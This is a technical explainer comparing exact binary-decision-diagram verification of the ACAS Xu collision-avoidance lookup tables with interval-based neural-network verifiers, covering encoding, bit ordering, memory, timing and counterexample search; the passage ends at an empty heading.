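# Exact verification of safety controllers with binary decision diagrams, compared with interval-based neural-network verifiers

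## What is being verified, and by which two methods?

A safety controller is a program that reads the state of a machine and its surroundings and chooses an action meant to prevent an accident. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program behaves as required on every input in a given set, whereas testing checks only a sample of those inputs. The right method of proof depends on how engineers store the controller. When the inputs take finitely many values, the whole decision logic fits in a table. A computer can compress this table into a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph on which it can check any yes-or-no statement about the decisions without approximation. When the controller is a neural network, whose inputs are real numbers, the usual tools compute limits on the network's outputs over whole ranges of inputs. Researchers have applied both methods to the aircraft collision-avoidance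 system ACAS Xu, so it is a natural case for comparing them.

### The controller

ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. A standards group called RTCA SC-147 developed it, as *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) recounts. The system tells the aircraft that carries it, the ownship, whether to turn in order to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that made ACAS Xu a test case for neural-network verification, list seven variables that describe an encounter:

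| Variable | Meaning | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | seconds |
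| a_prev | previous advisory | one of five |

The first five variables describe the encounter as seen from above. The vertical geometry enters only through τ, and a_prev is included to keep the system from switching between left and right from one second to the next. The output is one of five advisories. Clear of conflict means that no turn is necessary. Weak left and weak right are advisories to turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are advisories to turn at 3 degrees per second.

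Nobody wrote the rules that connect these inputs to these outputs by hand. The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities and each outcome carries a cost. A near collision costs a great deal, an unnecessary alert a little. Dynamic programming, a procedure that works out the value of present choices from the value of the states they lead to, then gives every advisory in every state a score for its expected long-run consequences. All of this happens offline, before any flight. On board, the system only looks up the five scores for the current state and issues the advisory with the best one. (In the tables as Katz and colleagues describe them, the lowest score is best. Other papers flip the sign.)

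A table needs finitely many rows, so the designers limited each variable to a finite set of grid values. Real measurements rarely fall on the grid, so the system rounds them to the nearest grid point. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores, and that removing some grid points where the scores vary smoothly cut this by a factor of 180. The remaining table has 120 million grid points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, and takes up a little over 2 GB.

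The literature contains more than one set of ACAS Xu tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses five tables, one for each previous advisory, each covering nearly 90 million states and taking up 944 MB. Together they cover about 450 million states, compared with 120 million for Julian and colleagues, and the grid has ten values of τ, compared with nine in the older design. Results about the networks and these tables therefore concern controllers that share a design but have different underlying data.

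### Why there are neural networks at all

Two gigabytes is easy to store on a modern laptop but a problem on an aircraft. Certifying new avionics hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something that would run on the computers already in service. Julian and colleagues thought a representation under 120 MB would be small enough. Memory is still limited. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 MB.

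Julian and colleagues tried several kinds of compression and settled on a neural network trained to reproduce the scores. Each unit in a layer of the network uses learned weights to sum the previous layer's values, then applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. A single large network needed only 2.4 MB, but it took about fifty times as long as a table lookup, which was too slow for a system that has one second between advisories and may face thirty intruders at once. They therefore trained a separate small network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ, giving 45 networks with five inputs and five output scores each. Only one network runs for any given state, and this is slightly faster than a lookup in the original table.

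In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, and the 45 networks together need less than 3 MB, while the table needs over 2 GB. In ten million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues found that the final networks had a marginally lower probability of a near mid-air collision than the table (1.451 against 1.472 in ten thousand), though they reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often. But averages over simulated encounters cannot rule out a small region of states in which a network gives a dangerous advisory, and Julian and colleagues pointed to formal verification as the next step.

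### Properties and answers

What a verifier checks is a property: a precise statement of what the controller must do for all inputs in a given set. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write this as an implication. For a controller f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the property is that

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, for every x.

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for ACAS Xu covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. X contains the encounters with a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second and an intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second. Y contains the outputs in which "clear of conflict" (no turn) does not have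 the best score. A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y, in this case a head-on encounter in which the controller advises no turn. One counterexample is enough to refute the property, but a proof must cover every input in X.

Another of the ten properties limits a score used to choose the advisory, rather than the advisory itself. It requires the score for clear of conflict to stay at or below 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. A verifier can check this on a table of scores or on a network that outputs scores, but not on a record that keeps only the winning advisory.

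A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a yes-or-no answer given enough time and memory. Definitions of completeness vary slightly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that a complete verifier confirm every true property, while Liu and colleagues also require that it never answer "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real. The stricter definition is more useful for comparing the two methods.

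Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A complete verifier eventually gives an answer, but it may take too long. CAISAR is a platform that passes the same query to several verifiers, and its tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* gives an example with the verifiers Marabou and nnenum. Given ten minutes to check the score property above on one of the 45 networks, Marabou timed out, while nnenum proved the property.

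"Exact" can apply to a description of a controller as well as to a verifier. A description is exact if it reproduces the behaviour of a stated model of the controller without approximation. When Boniol and colleagues call their diagrams exact, they mean that the diagrams give the same advisory as the table for every state on the grid. The 45 networks are not exact in this sense, because they only approximate the table they learned from. A verifier can still give an exact answer about a network if the network itself is treated as the controller.

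### Binary decision diagrams

A BDD represents a function that takes a number of bits and returns true or false. Its construction starts from the Shannon expansion, which splits any such function f on one of its bits, x, into two smaller functions.

f = (not x and f₀) or (x and f₁)

Here f₀ is f with x set to 0, and f₁ is f with x set to 1. Splitting f₀ and f₁ on a second bit, and so on until no bits are left, produces a decision tree. Each node tests a bit, and each path ends in true or false. For n bits the tree has 2ⁿ end points, so it is no smaller than a list of all cases.

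The savings come from two reduction rules that Bryant set out in 1986 in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*. The first deletes any node whose two branches lead to the same place, since its test makes no difference. When two nodes start identical subgraphs, the second rule keeps one copy and redirects to it every branch that led to the other.

Take the function (x and y) or (y and z), which Boniol and colleagues use as their illustration, and test the bits in the order x, z, y. The full tree has seven nodes: one for x, two for z and four for y. When x and z are both 0, the function is false whatever y is, so the first rule removes that y node. In the other three cases the function is true exactly when y is 1. Those three y nodes are identical, and the second rule merges them into one. Now the z node on the branch where x is 1 has both of its branches leading to the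 same y node, so it goes too. Three nodes are left:

| Node | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x (start) | go to z | go to y |
| z | false | go to y |
| y | false | true |

Evaluating the function means starting at x and following the branch that matches each variable's value. With x = 0, z = 1 and y = 1, the path passes through all three nodes and ends in true.

The size of the diagram depends on the order in which it tests the bits. With the order x, y, z, the same function needs four nodes, because the diagram has to test y separately on each side of x. Testing y first brings the number back to three. For larger functions, the choice of order can change the size exponentially.

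Bryant also required that every path test the bits in the same fixed order. For a given order, each function then has exactly one reduced diagram. The proof is by induction on the number of bits the function depends on. Suppose there are two reduced diagrams for f. Both must begin with the first bit in the order that affects f, since both branches of a test on any earlier bit would represent the same function, and the reduction rules would have removed that test. The two branches after the first test must represent f₀ and f₁. These depend on fewer bits, so by the induction hypothesis each has only one reduced diagram, and the two diagrams for f are therefore the same. Without a fixed order, one diagram could begin with x and the other with y, so the first step of the proof would fail. In a later paper on BDD software, Brace, Rudell and Bryant define a reduced diagram in a way that suits this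 proof, as one in which every node represents a different function.

Uniqueness makes the diagrams useful for verification. A program can test whether two functions are equal by comparing their diagrams, and whether a function is ever true by checking that its diagram is not just the single end point "false". If the function is "this state violates the property", the second check determines whether any state violates it. The hard part is building the diagram. ACAS Xu must first be converted into functions on bits with yes-or-no answers, which one can do by numbering the grid values in binary and asking a separate yes-or-no question for each advisory.

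### Neural-network verifiers

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network has a property for every input in a region, or to find a counterexample. The region contains infinitely many points, at least in theory, so the program cannot check them one by one. Most current verifiers start from the range of each input and compute lower and upper limits for each unit, layer by layer. If the limits on the outputs guarantee the property, the proof is complete. If the limits are too loose, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, uses a different method. It is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be satisfied, and it searches for an input that violates the property until it finds one or shows that none exists. The field now has an annual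 competition in which each query consists of a property, a network and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks in the latest round.

### A finite function and a continuous one

The two methods differ mainly in what they check. The BDD method checks a finite decision function, a table that assigns an advisory to each state on a fixed grid. A neural-network verifier checks a function on real numbers, so its proof must also cover every distance and angle between the grid points. The table doesn't need this additional coverage if the rounding step counts as part of the controller, because every measured encounter is rounded to a grid point and receives the advisory stored there.

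The same written property can require much less of the table than of a network. A narrow range of distances contains a continuum of inputs for the network but may contain only a few grid states, or none, and a property that covers no states is trivially true. A proof about one controller also does not carry over to the other. When Julian and colleagues compared their single large network with the table at every grid point, the two gave different best advisories in 2.02 percent of cases, or about 2.4 million states.

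## How is a controller's lookup table turned into a decision diagram?

A decision diagram tests bits, but a row of an ACAS Xu table describes a distance, two angles, two speeds and a time. Boniol and colleagues convert the table into a diagram in a few simple steps, but the choices made in these steps affect the diagram's size and which queries it can support.

### From a table row to thirty bits

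The previous advisory needs no bits because each of its five values has its own table. For each of the other six variables, Boniol and colleagues replace every grid value with an integer index, its position in the list of grid values. They write the index with the fewest bits that can represent every position in that list.

| Variable | Grid values | Bits | Available bit patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
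| τ (time to loss of vertical separation) | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| ρ (distance) | 41 | 6 | 64 |
| θ (direction of intruder) | 39 | 6 | 64 |
| ψ (heading of intruder) | 39 | 6 | 64 |
| v_own (ownship speed) | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| v_int (intruder speed) | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| All six together | 89,799,840 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

In ordinary binary, consecutive numbers can differ in several bits. For example, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so all three bits change. Boniol and colleagues instead use Gray code, in which consecutive numbers always differ in exactly one bit, so 3 is 010 and 4 is 110. They reason that advisories form contiguous regions, so neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, and a code that gives neighbours similar codes should give the diagram more identical parts to merge.

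This does happen in small cases. In ordinary binary, a diagram for "the index is 3 or 4" needs five nodes because it has to check the last two bits separately for 011 and 100. In Gray code, the two patterns are 010 and 110, so the diagram can skip the first bit and needs only two nodes.

But Gray code doesn't always help. A simple threshold such as "the index is at least 20" needs at most one node per bit in either code, if the diagram tests the highest bit first. For some functions Gray code looks worse. Gosti cites results by Meinel and Theobald on counters, circuits that step through the numbers in sequence. For an n-bit counter, the lower bound on the diagram's size is 5n − 3 nodes in ordinary binary and 10n − 11 in Gray code, or 27 against 49 for six bits. A counter is not much like a map of advisories, so these results aren't evidence that Gray code does harm here. However, Boniol and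 colleagues report no run with ordinary binary, so it is unclear how much of their compression, if any, comes from Gray code.

### One diagram per advisory

Each state now corresponds to a conjunction of thirty conditions, one for each bit, which is true only for that state. To build the diagram for strong left, Boniol and colleagues use "or" to join the conjunctions for all the states whose advisory in the table is strong left. Doing this for every advisory gives five diagrams per table.

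*Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers* (van der Velden, 2020), a master's thesis from Delft, contains a smaller example of the same construction. The system has two state variables, each with five grid values, and a switch that the controller sets to 0 or 1. Each state variable needs three bits and the switch needs one. The rule "in state (3, 4), set the switch to 1" becomes one conjunction over seven bits, and the whole controller is the "or" of all such conjunctions. The diagram takes both the state bits and the action bit as inputs, and returns true or false for that pair of state and action instead of returning an action. This suits controllers that allow several actions in the same state, which is common when software derives the controller from a specification.

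To limit memory use while joining 90 million conjunctions, Boniol and colleagues read the table in chunks, build a temporary diagram for each chunk and merge it into the diagrams for the advisories. They use CUDD, a software library that keeps a single copy of each distinct node as it works, so they never have to build the full decision tree.

### From five diagrams to one

Boniol and colleagues next check that the five diagrams give each state exactly one advisory. They combine every pair of diagrams with "and", and the result is always false, so no state has two advisories. They also combine all five with "or" and report that the result is always true, so every state has at least one.

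This makes one of the five diagrams redundant, since a state that belongs to none of the other four must belong to the fifth. Boniol and colleagues drop the largest diagram and define its advisory as "none of the others". The largest diagram may not be the one that covers the most states, because a large region with a simple boundary can have a small diagram. For the table in which the previous advisory is strong right, they drop the diagram for "weak left" and keep the one for "clear of conflict", even though "clear of conflict" covers a large share of the states.

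Two extra bits, called selectors, then join the four remaining diagrams into one. For the same table, the assignment is:

| Advisory | bdd1 | bdd0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear of conflict | 1 | 1 |
| Strong left | 0 | 1 |
| Weak right | 1 | 0 |
| Strong right | 0 | 0 |

The combined function is the "or" of (sel_a and root_a) over the four advisories, where sel_a is the selector pattern of advisory a and root_a is its diagram. The selectors stay at the top of the diagram, so a program first selects an advisory and then follows the thirty bits of the state. This is close to the Delft layout, in which the action is also an input. To find the advisory for a state, the program may have to check all four, and if every result is false, the advisory is the fifth. An algebraic decision diagram (ADD), whose end points can hold labels as well as true and false, would give the advisory in a single pass.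 Boniol and colleagues do not compare the two designs.

Finally, they translate the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code, which run without CUDD, and compare the code's output with every entry in the tables. This comparison is the best evidence that the encoding is exact, because a mistake in the numbering, merging or translation would have shown up as a mismatch.

### Bit patterns that name no state

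There are 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states, but thirty bits have 1,073,741,824 patterns, so only about 8.4 percent of the patterns represent a real state. Each of the other 984 million contains at least one impossible index, such as a fourteenth value of τ, which has only ten.

A BDD must still return true or false for these patterns. If each diagram contains only the conjunctions for its own states, as Boniol and colleagues describe, then all five return false on every unused pattern. The "or" of the five would then be true on only 8.4 percent of patterns, and the check that it is always true would fail. Boniol and colleagues must either have assigned the unused patterns to some advisory or have run the check only on patterns that name real states, but they do not explain which.

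There are two easy ways to handle the unused bit patterns. One is to build a mask, a small diagram that is true exactly when every index is in range, and combine it with the other diagrams using "and". The BDD library BuDDy has a function for this, described in *BDD fdd_domain ( int )* (2007). The other way is to assign the unused patterns to whichever advisories make the diagrams smallest, since no real encounter will produce them.

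The problem is worse when one advisory is defined as "none of the others", because without a mask this definition can be true on all 984 million unused patterns. This is harmless in flight, where the rounding step always produces a real index. But in verification, a search for states whose advisory is weak left could return a pattern that corresponds to no state, and a count of such states could be too high by more than ten times the size of the table.

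A property that holds for all patterns also holds for the ones that represent real states, so unused patterns cannot cause a false proof. They can cause false alarms, but Boniol and colleagues looked up their counterexamples in the original tables and found that the violations were real. Their yes-or-no results therefore hold even without the mask, but counting violations with the same construction requires adding it.

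### The order of the bits

Boniol and colleagues first order the bits as the table does: all the bits of τ, then those of ρ, θ, ψ, v_own and v_int, with the most significant bit of each first. For the table in which the previous advisory is strong right, this order gives a diagram with 902,180 nodes. CUDD can reorder the bits during construction to look for a smaller diagram, which reduces the count by 46 percent, to 483,638.

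The new order mixes bits from different variables. It begins with the two highest bits of the distance, followed by the two highest bits of each angle and each speed. The diagram therefore determines the approximate values of all five variables before it tests the remaining bits. The four bits of τ are among the last five.

When Boniol and colleagues restart the search from this order, CUDD returns almost the same order, which they take as a sign that it is close to optimal. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a search that makes gradual improvements stops when no small change helps, even if a very different order would be much better.

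They also conclude from the late position of τ that it has limited influence on the advisory, and suggest that dividing the neural networks by τ, as the designers of the 45 networks did, may not have been the best choice. But a late position doesn't imply limited influence. In the earlier example, (x and y) or (y and z), the smallest diagram can test y last, although y matters most because the function is false whenever y is 0. A late position means that the tests on that variable are easy to share, which can happen because the variable works the same way in many situations.

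Direct evidence that τ matters also comes from *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, who worked with an earlier ACAS Xu table. They compared the advisories for a head-on encounter at τ = 0 and τ = 60 seconds. They say the advisories should differ significantly, because the intruder is much farther away vertically at 60 seconds. One of their compressed tables gave the same advisories in both cases, which they count as an error.

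### Memory

Boniol and colleagues compile the C code and compare its size with the sizes of the alternatives. Each column corresponds to a previous advisory, and sizes are in megabytes.

| Representation | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | 944 | 944 | 944 | 944 | 944 |
| BDD | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
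| Neural networks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Networks with safety net | at least 65 | at least 65 | at least 65 | at least 65 | at least 65 |

The five diagrams total 11.9 MB, compared with 4,720 MB for the five tables, and each diagram is between 337 and 524 times smaller than its table. The comparison favors the diagrams, because a table stores a score for every advisory while a diagram stores only the best-scoring one. Boniol and colleagues note this and suggest dividing the table size by ten, which gives about 94 MB per table.

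Even that overstates the diagram's contribution. Three bits are enough to encode one of five advisories, so a plain list of the winning advisory for all 89,799,840 states would take up about 34 MB. The BDD is 12 to 19 times smaller than that list. Most of the overall reduction therefore comes from discarding the scores, and the diagram contributes the rest. The BDD is still small enough for nearly any flight computer.

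The safety net in the last row consists of fragments of the original table, which the controller uses wherever the networks are unreliable. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explores this arrangement as a route to certification. The 65 MB figure is a minimum because it comes from a doctoral thesis that holds one of the original table's variables fixed. To justify the safety net, Boniol and colleagues test five of the networks against their tables. In states where the table advises a turn, the networks give the same advisory only 57 to 70 percent of the time.

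Those rates may be low partly because the networks learned from an older table. Julian, Lopez and colleagues found that a larger single network reproduced 90 to 94 percent of the turning advisories in the table it had learned from. Networks trained on the newer tables might therefore need a smaller safety net, though at 90 percent agreement they would still be far from exact.

Boniol and colleagues compare their diagrams only with tables and networks, but decision trees can also compress a controller exactly. A tree can test a condition such as "the distance is below 5,000 feet" directly, whereas a BDD tests one bit at a time. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) compares the two on controllers that allow several actions per state. The trees are orders of magnitude smaller in all but two cases, even when compared with the smallest BDD from twenty attempts. Some of that advantage may come from being free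 to choose among the allowed actions, which is not possible with ACAS Xu. Among other controllers with a single action per state, BDDs were the smallest representation in three cases.

BDDs can merge identical parts that a tree has to repeat. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Nobody seems to have tried either trees or this combination on these ACAS Xu tables. BDDs also may not do as well on other controllers as they do here. *Optimal Symbolic Controllers Determinization for BDD storage* (2018) reports that controllers for practical applications can easily reach hundreds of megabytes even when stored as BDDs.

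### Speed

Boniol and colleagues measure speed by evaluating ten million random encounter states on each platform. They use only the table for when the previous advisory was "strong right", whose diagram is among the largest, to make the test as hard as possible for the BDD. All times are in microseconds.

| Platform | Network, average | Network, longest | BDD, average | BDD, longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
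| Desktop (Intel Core i7) | 1.584 | 3,010 | 0.453 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514.137 | 16,358 | 7.384 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 71.611 | 5,267 | 2.860 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 278.890 | 4,574 | 5.396 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 198.899 | 1,400 | 3.136 | 188 |
| ZCU102 (FPGA) | not tested | not tested | 1.408 | 2.18 |

On the four embedded boards, the BDD is on average 25 to 70 times faster than the network. The original table was too large to load on any of the boards. It did fit on the desktop, where a lookup took 123 microseconds on average, far longer than with the BDD or the network.

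Some of these figures are hard to explain. The shortest time for a network on the desktop is 0.009 microseconds, but a network of this size needs about 13,000 multiplications. No desktop processor core can do that many in that time, so some of the timed calls probably did not run the whole network. The table lookup is also oddly slow. Julian, Lopez and colleagues measured 320 microseconds for their larger network and found it about a hundred times slower than a lookup, which puts a lookup at roughly three microseconds. An optimised matrix arithmetic library cut their network's time to 77 microseconds. Such rankings evidently depend a good deal on the software around the controller.

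The longest times are also not guaranteed limits. A pass through the diagram tests each bit at most once, so the work per decision can't vary by a factor of thousands. The long delays on the desktop and the boards more likely come from the operating system interrupting the program. On the FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a particular task, the program ran without an operating system and the slowest evaluation took 2.18 microseconds, which supports this explanation.

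However, the one diagram took up more than 70 percent of the FPGA's 32 megabits (4 MB) of main on-chip memory. All five diagrams would need about three times what the chip has.

For ACAS Xu, these differences in average speed matter little, because the system has a second to decide and even on the slowest board a network could evaluate thirty intruders in about 15 milliseconds. The BDD's advantage is its small, fixed limit on the number of steps, which makes it easier to show that a decision will always arrive on time.

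### What the diagram leaves out

The diagrams record which advisory wins, but not by how much. For a single intruder in a known position, the winner is all the controller needs. With two intruders it has to compromise, and for that it needs the scores. Suppose that lower scores are better and that two intruders produce these invented values:

| | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
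| Intruder A | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Intruder B | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Worse of the two | 9 | 9 | 4 |

The best response to intruder A alone is weak left, and the best response to intruder B alone is weak right, but each is terrible for the other intruder. Strong left is acceptable for both. The controller finds it by comparing the worse of the two scores for each advisory, and adding the scores gives the same answer. A controller that stores only the best advisory for each intruder cannot determine that strong left is better. Boniol and colleagues therefore limit their diagrams to encounters with one intruder.

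Even one intruder can be a problem, because sensors are imperfect. Julian, Lopez and colleagues describe how ACAS Xu deals with this: it represents the uncertain position as several possible states s⁽ⁱ⁾, each with a weight b(s⁽ⁱ⁾), and chooses the advisory a with the best weighted total

Σᵢ b(s⁽ⁱ⁾) Q(s⁽ⁱ⁾, a),

where Q is the score in the table. This calculation needs the scores of every advisory in every possible state. The diagrams that Boniol and colleagues built suit a simpler system, which looks up a single rounded state. They can't replace the tables in one that averages over uncertain positions.

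Boniol and colleagues estimate that putting the minimum score back would take about 15 additional bits and make the diagrams substantially larger. If 15 bits hold one score, all five scores would need about 75. The diagrams would also grow because the scores keep changing within the large regions where the winning advisory stays the same, which leaves much less to merge.

Julian, Lopez and colleagues had this problem when they compressed the scores themselves. They split their table of just over 2 GB into 25 smaller ones, looked for near-duplicates and used the symmetry between left and right turns. The most accurate version was still 813 MB and changed the best advisory in 0.34 percent of states. The smallest was 173 MB but changed it in 11.6 percent.

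Boniol and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, making room for the scores by handling the large clear-of-conflict regions separately. The diagram could then return any value in those regions, and standard BDD operations can use that freedom to make it smaller.

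## How does a decision diagram prove a property or find a counterexample?

Once a controller is expressed as a function on bits, a property of the controller can be expressed as a function on the same bits, and a program can check the property by combining the two functions. Bryant's *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary-Decision Diagrams* describes the general approach, which is to encode every variation in a system's conditions with Boolean variables and then evaluate the system for all variations together through a sequence of operations on diagrams.

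### The emptiness test

Boniol and colleagues use three diagrams. The controller diagram takes the bits of a state and the bits that name an advisory, and is true if the controller gives that advisory in that state. The condition diagram is true for the states that the property covers. The requirement diagram is true for the acceptable advisories. A violation is a case where the first two are true and the third is false, so the program computes

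controller and condition and (not requirement)

and checks whether the result is ever true. If it never is, the property holds in every state that the condition covers. Otherwise, each assignment of bits that makes it true is a counterexample.

The check is shorter when each advisory has a separate diagram. If the property requires clear of conflict, the violations are the states that satisfy the property's condition but not the clear-of-conflict diagram. Negating a diagram only requires swapping its true and false end points, but this version of the check needs the mask for unused bit patterns.

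The longer version can miss violations because the combined diagram that Boniol and colleagues build has no selector pattern for the advisory they drop, which is weak left in the table for strong right. Suppose a property requires the advisory clear of conflict, and the controller wrongly advises weak left in some state. The combined diagram is false for that state under every selector pattern, so the intersection doesn't contain the violation, and the program could report that a false property holds. Using all five diagrams avoids this error, as does the shorter version. Boniol and colleagues don't say which they used. They confirmed their counterexamples in the original tables, but that check can't reveal violations the program missed.

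### A toy controller

Consider a controller that knows the distance d to an obstacle, from 0 to 3, and whether the obstacle is closing in. Two bits store the distance: d1 is worth 2 and d0 is worth 1. The flag c is 1 if the obstacle is closing. The controller decides only whether to turn:

TURN = (not d1) and ((not d0) or c)

| Distance | Not closing (c = 0) | Closing (c = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
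| 0 | turn | turn |
| 1 | no turn | turn |
| 2 | no turn | no turn |
| 3 | no turn | no turn |

If the diagram tests the bits in the order d1, d0, c, it has three nodes. Swapping its end points gives the diagram for "no turn":

| Node | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (start, tests d1) | go to B | true |
| B (tests d0) | false | go to C |
| C (tests c) | true | false |

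The property "at distance 0, turn" has the condition (not d1) and (not d0). When both bits are 0, the path through the table goes from A to B and ends in false. For all other inputs, the condition is false. The intersection of the condition and the function in the table is therefore false for every input, which proves the property.

The property "when the obstacle is closing, turn" has the condition c, whose diagram D is a single node that leads to false if c is 0 and to true if c is 1. To check the property, the program intersects A with D.

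### Combining two diagrams

Bryant gives one procedure for combining two diagrams with "and", "or" or any other operation on two truth values. It follows from the Shannon expansion. For "and", with x as the earliest bit that either function tests,

f and g = (not x and (f₀ and g₀)) or (x and (f₁ and g₁)).

The program sets x to 0 in both functions and combines the results, then does the same with x set to 1. The two answers become the branches of a new node that tests x. If one function doesn't depend on x, it stays the same in both cases. The recursion stops when the answer is obvious, as with "false and g", which is false, or "true and g", which is g.

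For A and D, the steps are:

1. The earliest bit is d1, which D does not test. The program needs "B and D" for the 0 branch and "true and D" for the 1 branch. The second of these is just D.
2. For "B and D", the earliest bit is d0. The 0 branch is "false and D", which is false. The 1 branch is "C and D".
3. C and D both test c. If c is 0, C is true and D is false. If c is 1, C is false and D is true. Either way the result is false, so "C and D" is false and needs no node.
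4. Both branches of "B and D" are now false, so it is false too.
5. The final diagram has a node that tests d1, with false on its 0 branch and D on its 1 branch.

This is the function "d1 and c". It isn't always false, so the property fails.

Without stored results, every call could lead to two more, and the number of calls could double with each bit. Bryant's program stores the result for each pair of nodes and looks it up if the pair comes up again. A pair consists of one node from each diagram, so the number of different pairs is at most the product of the two diagrams' sizes. Each pair needs a fixed amount of work, so the total time is at most proportional to this product. In Bryant's experiments, 40 to 50 percent of lookups found a stored result. The savings were larger than these percentages suggest, because one stored result can replace a long chain of calls.

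Checking whether the finished diagram is empty takes constant time, because the program only has to see whether the diagram is the single end point "false", no matter how large the original diagrams were.

The hard part is building the intersection, which can be slow even when the result is empty. Bryant conjectured that the procedure could be refined to take time proportional to the combined size of the two inputs and the output. *Counterexamples to the Long-standing Conjecture on the Complexity of BDD Binary Operations* (Yoshinaka, Kawahara and colleagues, 2012) shows that this is false for Bryant's algorithm and the existing ones based on it. It constructs pairs of functions that are never true together, but whose diagrams force the program to compare a huge number of node pairs before returning "false". With 131,072 nodes in each diagram, the CUDD library took 393 seconds, and each doubling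 of the diagrams' size made the computation take about four times as long. Yoshinaka and colleagues describe their examples as artificial and the bit order as far from optimal, and they still consider Bryant's conjecture a good estimate for many practical cases.

Boniol and colleagues report no running times for their property checks, but a rough upper limit can be calculated from the sizes of the diagrams. In the original bit order, their diagram for the strong-right table has 902,180 nodes. A condition that limits distance, both angles and both speeds to one range each needs at most 47 nodes in that order, since each range needs at most two nodes per bit. The check therefore involves at most about 42 million pairs of nodes, or 85 million calls. The example that took CUDD 393 seconds involved at least 4.3 billion calls, or about 11 million per second, so at the same speed the check would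 take less than eight seconds. Reordering the bits roughly halves the controller's diagram, but it can enlarge the condition's diagram, which must then track several ranges at once.

The product bound applies to a single operation on two diagrams. If a property combines many conditions, the bound is the product of the sizes of all their diagrams. Some more complicated operations have no such bound. NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company, reports that its researchers proved certain BDD operations take exponential time in the worst case.

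### Finding and counting counterexamples

Any path from the start of the final diagram to true gives a counterexample. In the toy example, the diagram for "d1 and c" has only one such path, with d1 = 1 and c = 1. The path doesn't test d0, which can be 0 or 1, so it gives two counterexamples, distance 2 and distance 3, both with the obstacle closing. In the table of decisions, these are the only two closing states without a turn.

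Finding a path is fast because every decision node in a reduced diagram can reach true. A node that couldn't would represent the function "always false", and the reduction rules would have replaced it with the false end point. A program can therefore follow any branch that doesn't lead directly to false, and it never has to go back more than one step. For ACAS Xu, the program tests at most thirty bits of the state.

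A program can also count the counterexamples without listing them. It works upwards from the end points, where false counts as 0 and true as 1. Each node's count is the sum of the counts on its two branches, and a branch's count doubles for every bit that the branch skips. In the toy example, D has one solution. The 1 branch of the d1 node leads to D and skips d0, so its count is 2. Its 0 branch leads to false and adds nothing, so the total is 2. (Bryant's original formula doubled once too often on each branch. It would have given 8 here, the number of states in the whole system. Adnan Darwiche pointed out the error in 2001.)

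Counting solutions takes one pass through the diagram, whereas listing them takes time proportional to their number. Bryant therefore advises against listing all solutions just to find one of a particular kind. To check whether any violation occurs within 5,000 feet, an engineer can instead intersect the violations with that condition and follow one path in the result.

### Is the diagram necessary?

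A property of a single decision could be checked directly on the lookup tables with a loop that tests each row against the property, then counts and prints the violations. The loop could compare variables with each other just as easily. Boniol and colleagues describe verification directly on the tables as computationally prohibitive, but this is hard to accept for such properties, because they went through every row of each table to build the diagrams and again to check the C code.

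Repeated queries take less computation with the diagram, since it has far fewer nodes than the table has rows. The diagram becomes essential when there are too many states for any table. Bryant verified a 64-bit arithmetic unit, which has about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, by building one set of diagrams from the circuit and another from its specification and checking that they were the same. This took 96 minutes on a computer that ran about a million instructions per second. The largest diagram had 2,897 nodes.

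### Comparing variables with each other

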